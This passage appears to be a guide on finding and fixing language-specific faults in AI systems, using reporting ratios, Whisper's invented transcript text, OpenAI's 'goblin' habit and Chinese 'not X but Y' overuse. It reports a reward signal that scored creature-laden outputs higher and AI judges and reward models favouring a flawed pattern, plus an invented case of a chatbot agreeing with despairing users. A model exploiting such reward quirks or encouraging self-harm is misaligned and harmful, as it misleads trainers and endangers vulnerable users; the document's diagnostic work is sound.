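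Reports in one group can still differ in severity, and some may not belong there. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in four of 16 transcribed conversations. One was a subtitle credit at the end. In another conversation, a woman was talking about her mother's death and Whisper added "My wife, whom I loved so much." The second error is more serious because it changes what a bereaved person appears to have said. The researchers could not find a pattern in when the inventions occurred, so a lab should not assume that silence caused them all. The lab could replace the audio just before each invented sentence with speech or silence and see which sentences disappear.

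### A large change in a small language

All the figures in this example are invented. A chatbot gives dangerous answers in 0.1% of conversations, in every language. After an update, the rate in one language rises to 2%, twenty times as high. That language accounts for 0.2% of conversations, so the overall rate becomes

0.998 × 0.1% + 0.002 × 2% ≈ 0.104%

In a sample of a million conversations, the number of failures would rise from 1,000 to 1,038. A count of that size varies by about 32 in either direction by chance, so the rise in the total would not be cause for concern. The sample contains 2,000 conversations in the affected language, and failures among them would rise from two to 40.

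This is visible only if the chart has a separate line for the language, which also needs its own sample, as Kannada does.

### Reporting ratios and minimum counts

A company usually knows how many reports it received but not how many failures went unreported. Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects, so they look for drugs with an unusually high share of reports about one reaction. A company can use the same method by comparing languages instead of drugs and types of failure instead of reactions. The *reporting ratio* is then the share of reports in one language that describe a given type of failure, divided by the share among all other reports.

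Suppose a lab has received these reports (the numbers are again invented):

| | Self-harm | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| All other languages | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Self-harm makes up 30% of the Swahili reports (12 of 40) and 3% of the others (300 of 10,000), so the reporting ratio is 10, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 16. Although the lab received 25 times as many self-harm reports in other languages, the higher share among the Swahili reports needs explaining.

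*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review of these methods in drug safety, gives two common sets of rules for when a ratio deserves attention. One requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4, which means the counts are unlikely to be due to chance. The other requires at least three (sometimes five) reports and a confidence interval entirely above 1. The Swahili figures easily meet both sets of rules, with a chi-square of about 88.

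The minimum count matters most when there are few reports. Suppose the lab received four reports in Lao, one of them about self-harm. That is 25% of the Lao reports, compared with 3% for everyone else, a ratio of about 8. The usual formula puts the lower end of the confidence interval at 1.5. But if Lao speakers reported self-harm exactly as often as everyone else, a set of four reports would still include at least one about self-harm 11% of the time. The formula is unreliable for such small numbers, and requiring at least three self-harm reports prevents the false alarm.

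A lab that compares 50 types of complaint in 60 languages makes 3,000 comparisons. If 2.5% of them pass the test by chance, the lab will have 75 false alarms. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) advises regulators to reduce false alarms by raising the required number of reports rather than the required ratio. Requiring a higher ratio would hide reactions that are real but only moderately more common with the drug.

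Requiring a minimum count before reading reports would be dangerous. The single Lao report might come from someone like Viktoria, and it went to a person at the second step, before anyone calculated a ratio. The lab uses the count only to decide whether it has evidence of a pattern in Lao. Drug regulators similarly use separate methods for certain serious reactions, which they call designated medical events.

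#### What a high ratio can mean

A reporting ratio compares complaints, so it can change even when the chatbot doesn't. If the complaint form is awkward in Swahili, people may use it only for emergencies. If the form improved and Swahili speakers sent another 360 reports about minor annoyances, self-harm would account for 12 of 400 reports, or 3%. The ratio, previously 10, would fall to 1, even though the same 12 people were in trouble. Many complaints about a broken keyboard setting would also lower the ratio.

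Publicity and copied reports can push the ratio up instead. Wu and colleagues point out that several replies in one online thread aren't independent evidence, because the people replying have seen the same examples. If ten of the 12 Swahili reports were copies of the other two, the lab would have two self-harm reports out of 30. The ratio would drop to about 2 and the count would fall below the minimum, but the lab would still need to investigate both conversations.

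Some failures produce no unusual ratio. If an update made a chatbot equally likely in every language to encourage despairing users to harm themselves, the share of Swahili reports about self-harm would rise along with the share in every other language. The lab would have to notice that self-harm reports had increased overall. The European Medicines Agency recommends tracking the number of reports over time as well as ratios, but warns that a rise may come from more people using the product.

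The agency also cites evidence that analyzing large international databases separately by region or age can find more real reactions with fewer false alarms. Small databases may not benefit. A lab with four Lao reports can analyze them together with reports in Thai, Khmer or other languages in which it suspects the same fault, as long as it keeps the language label on every report.

### Tracing the goblins

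OpenAI found the source of ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins by dividing its data in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the investigation began when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen goblins in a few responses asked colleagues to include the word "goblin" in their search for verbal tics. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, but occasional mentions did not look alarming.

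The creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time the analysts compared the personalities that users could select. One of them, called Nerdy, accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions. Relative to its share of responses, it mentioned goblins

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

times as often as the rest of ChatGPT. The same sum works for languages. In the invented example of the failed update, 0.2% of conversations produced about 3.9% of the failures, which gives a ratio of 20.

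OpenAI could count mentions of goblins in the model's responses, so its result, unlike a count of complaints, did not depend on which users reported the problem. But a search for the English word "goblin" would miss the Chinese word 哥布林. Dangerous replies about self-harm are harder to count because they may contain no telltale word.

The analysts knew from the ratio where to look, but not what caused the habit. They then used the coding tool Codex to compare training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs for the same tasks that did not. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

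That reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. OpenAI thinks the habit spread because later training reused text that the model had written. The engineers found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training examples, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. They also found mentions of frogs, but most of those were legitimate.

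A fault concentrated in one language could spread to others through training data. If a model wrote bad Swahili examples and the lab used them to train its successor, the fault might appear in other languages whose users had never reported it. Testing only Swahili after repairing the fault would miss this.

OpenAI ran its first search in November 2025 and retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. The process took months even though the word was English, the staff kept running into it, and the company could search its own traffic. A lab should expect an equally subtle fault in Burmese to take longer unless somebody is looking for it.

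### A writing habit in Chinese

Some complaints are about sentences that are correct on their own. Chinese users, for example, have complained that chatbots overuse the pattern 不是 X，而是 Y (*bushi X, ershi Y*, "not X but Y"). People write this way too, so a reviewer who received a single example could reasonably close the report.

Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to five commercial models and counted how often the pattern appeared. It appeared 0.94 times per 10,000 characters in a set of human texts and between 2.4 and 8.7 times in the models' responses, or 2.5 to 9.2 times as often. These multiples are approximate because the human texts answered different questions and contained only 38 examples of the pattern. But all five models used it more often than people did, even though the human count included some forms that the model count left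 out.

To find out whether the models used the pattern badly or just too often, the researchers sorted 307 examples into three categories. A use was *substantive* if the context had raised the rejected idea and rejecting it added something. It was *optional* if it was correct but unneeded, and *defective* if it was false, misrepresented someone's view or hindered the reader.

| | Substantive | Optional | Defective |
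|---|---|---|---|
| Models, 307 uses | 45.9% | 52.8% | 1.3% |
| People, 33 uses | 63.6% | 33.3% | 3.0% |

Only one human sentence was defective. Only four of the models' uses were defective, so a test for errors would have found almost nothing. The main complaint, that the models keep denying things nobody suggested, is about the optional uses. With 33 human examples, the 33.3% could be off by 16 points either way. An AI model produced the labels and people then audited them, but a difference this subtle is a good reason to have Chinese readers label from the start.

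In one example, the model wrote in a commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title that the title was not due to his finally having won. Nobody had suggested that it was, and the denial makes no sense because having the title means having won. An AI judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it because it read smoothly.

The judge's preference was typical. Both AI judges that Peng and colleagues tested slightly favoured the pattern, whether or not the context called for it. Where the pattern was optional, three of five reward models also preferred it to a version with the two halves swapped, in about 68 to 77% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. A lab that used such models to screen complaints about the habit would probably dismiss many of the complaints.

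As with the goblins, the researchers looked for a cause in training. In all five families of open models they examined, the pattern became more common after the models learned from example answers. It increased again after a later stage of training on people's preferences in the two families where they could test this. These comparisons don't show that preference training caused the pattern in the commercial models, because 10 of the 12 open models still used it less than people did.

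The English equivalent is a well-known chatbot habit, so the cause may have little to do with Chinese. A lab could check by giving each version of a model matched tasks in both languages and counting how often the habit appears. It would need to define the habit separately for each language, because Wu and colleagues note that lists of overused English words transfer poorly to Chinese.

A filter that removed every instance would also remove the 46% that were useful, so native reviewers would have to mark good and bad uses for the next round of training. This is a lot of work for a minor annoyance, and a lab might reasonably fix a dangerous answer in Swahili first. It should still count how often the habit occurs so it can tell whether the next model is worse.

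### Which fault to fix first

The easiest way to order a list of faults is by the number of reports, and it puts small languages at the bottom almost automatically. In this invented list, the last column shows the lowest rate that is reasonably consistent with the number of reports, using the lower end of a 95% interval:

| Fault | Language | Reports | Users | Reports per million users | Lowest plausible rate |
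|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers are too long | English | 4,000 | 400 million | 10 | 9.7 |
| Opening hours are out of date | Spanish | 600 | 60 million | 10 | 9.2 |
| Agrees with despairing users | Swahili | 12 | 400,000 | 30 | 15.5 |
| Switches to Danish | Faroese | 1 | 5,000 | 200 | 5.1 |

Sorting reports by volume puts long-winded English answers first and the Swahili fault below every English complaint with 13 or more reports. Sorting by reports per user is no better, because it puts a single Faroese report first. Sorting by the lowest plausible rate of reports per user puts the Swahili fault first and the Faroese one last, because it allows for how little one report can establish.

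The lab should sort faults by severity before considering any of these numbers. The Swahili fault would belong first even if its rate were half as high. Within each level of severity, it is reasonable to order faults by their lowest plausible rate, as long as the lab remembers that people who can't find or read the form send no reports.

A lab could also reserve some of its investigations, perhaps a fifth, for languages that each account for less than 1% of use. Some of these investigations will displace work on more serious faults, but without them the lab may never learn enough about a small language to know which of the model's faults in that language are serious.

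### Retesting the repair

Each report should go to people who can fix the cause of the fault. Reports of invented subtitle credits should go to the people who train Whisper, and reports of a wrong helpline number to the product team. The native-speaking reviewer needs to stay involved, because an engineer who can't read Swahili can't tell whether the new reply is better.

A quick fix may be useful while the slower one is under way. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblins, so the company added an instruction to Codex to keep them out. Whisper's users similarly used a list of invented phrases to delete from transcripts. But people do sometimes thank their viewers, and a filter that deletes the phrase everywhere will also delete it when someone actually said it. Zolkepli found that the list works only on recordings already identified as containing no speech.

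Zolkepli also tested two versions of Whisper that the Malaysian group Mesolitica had retrained, partly on recordings without speech so that the model would learn to stay quiet. Here each is compared with the OpenAI model it started from:

| Test | Turbo | Malaysian turbo | Large-v2 | Malaysian large-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote words over silence | 59.5% | 16.7% | 85.7% | 35.7% |
| Recovered phrases somebody did say | 68.0% | 41.1% | 63.6% | 31.3% |
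| Word errors in clear English speech | 3.5% | 10.6% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Character errors, typical language of 58 | 7.8% | 126% | 9.7% | 105% |

The last figure can exceed 100% because it counts extra characters as errors. Both versions produced much less invented text, but they also omitted many phrases that speakers had said. The Malaysian large-v2 improved in English while becoming useless in most other languages. Mesolitica built these models for Malay, so it may not mind the decline in other languages. But a company that serves speakers of all languages would have approved that version if it had retested only in English.

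Zolkepli tried to avoid the trade-off by adding synthetic recordings in which a voice says the phrases Whisper tends to invent. The model could then learn to write those phrases when they are spoken and leave them out when they are not. In the best version, the rate at which the model wrote words over silence fell from 61.9% to 2.4%, and its recovery of spoken phrases rose from 69.8% to 82.7%. But its average character error rate across the 58 languages worsened from 30.5% to 39.8%, so the repair needs more work before a multilingual product could use it.

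The retest should cover the original complaint, the comparison languages and a broad sample of other languages. It should also include requests the model should answer, in case the model has merely learned to say less. The number of attempts limits what a clean result can show. With no failures in 300 independent tries, the lab can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. With no failures in 20 tries, it can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 14%.

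Whisper's faults can also persist in other models after Whisper itself is fixed. Other developers have trained speech models on its transcripts, usually after filtering out the invented lines. Zolkepli argues that these models can still invent text during silence, because their training data contains no examples of silence paired with the correct empty transcript. A lab that finds a fault of this kind should tell the developers who have built on its model.

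### Replies and performance measures

The lab should answer the person who complained in the language they wrote in. The answer should state whether the lab reproduced the failure, what it changed and when it tested the change. A general assurance such as "We take your safety seriously" would not have told Svitlana anything about her daughter's conversations. If investigators couldn't reproduce the failure, they can ask for the one missing detail that would help most.

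To find out whether all this works, a lab has to measure it by language. Suppose it answers 10,000 reports in other languages after two days each and 40 Swahili reports after 30 days each. The average is

(10,000 × 2 + 40 × 30) ÷ 10,040 ≈ 2.1 days

which looks excellent. (These numbers are invented too.) A company that published only that average could leave every Swahili speaker waiting a month. Two figures for each language would be more useful, the median time to a reply from a person and the share of urgent reports that a person read within an hour.

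When a lab calculates its average time to close reports, it should include unanswered ones. Otherwise, a complaint it ignores for a year doesn't affect the average, and closing difficult cases as "could not reproduce" improves it. Publishing the share of reports that reviewers reproduced in each language would make such closures harder to hide. A low share in Kannada could mean that Kannada speakers send poor reports or that nobody at the lab is testing them properly, so an outside Kannada speaker should recheck some of the closed cases.

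The European Medicines Agency judges a system for detecting side effects by how many known reactions it finds, how many of its alarms are real and how long it takes to raise them. A lab can measure the same things with faults it already knows about. Its local partners could submit realistic reports of those faults, recorded in a sealed list so that the lab can remove them from its statistics. If engineers learn of 18 of 20 such faults in French but only 5 of 20 in Hausa, the reporting system is not working properly in Hausa. The partners should avoid staging emergencies, which would take reviewers away from real ones.

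These scores are best for comparing arrangements within one lab, because they depend on which faults the partners choose. Small samples also limit comparisons between languages. With 20 test reports in each, scores of 16 and 14 are no evidence of a difference. The most informative figure for a small language may be the number of its reports that led to a confirmed repair, even if there are only two in a year, because anyone can then ask what happened to the rest.
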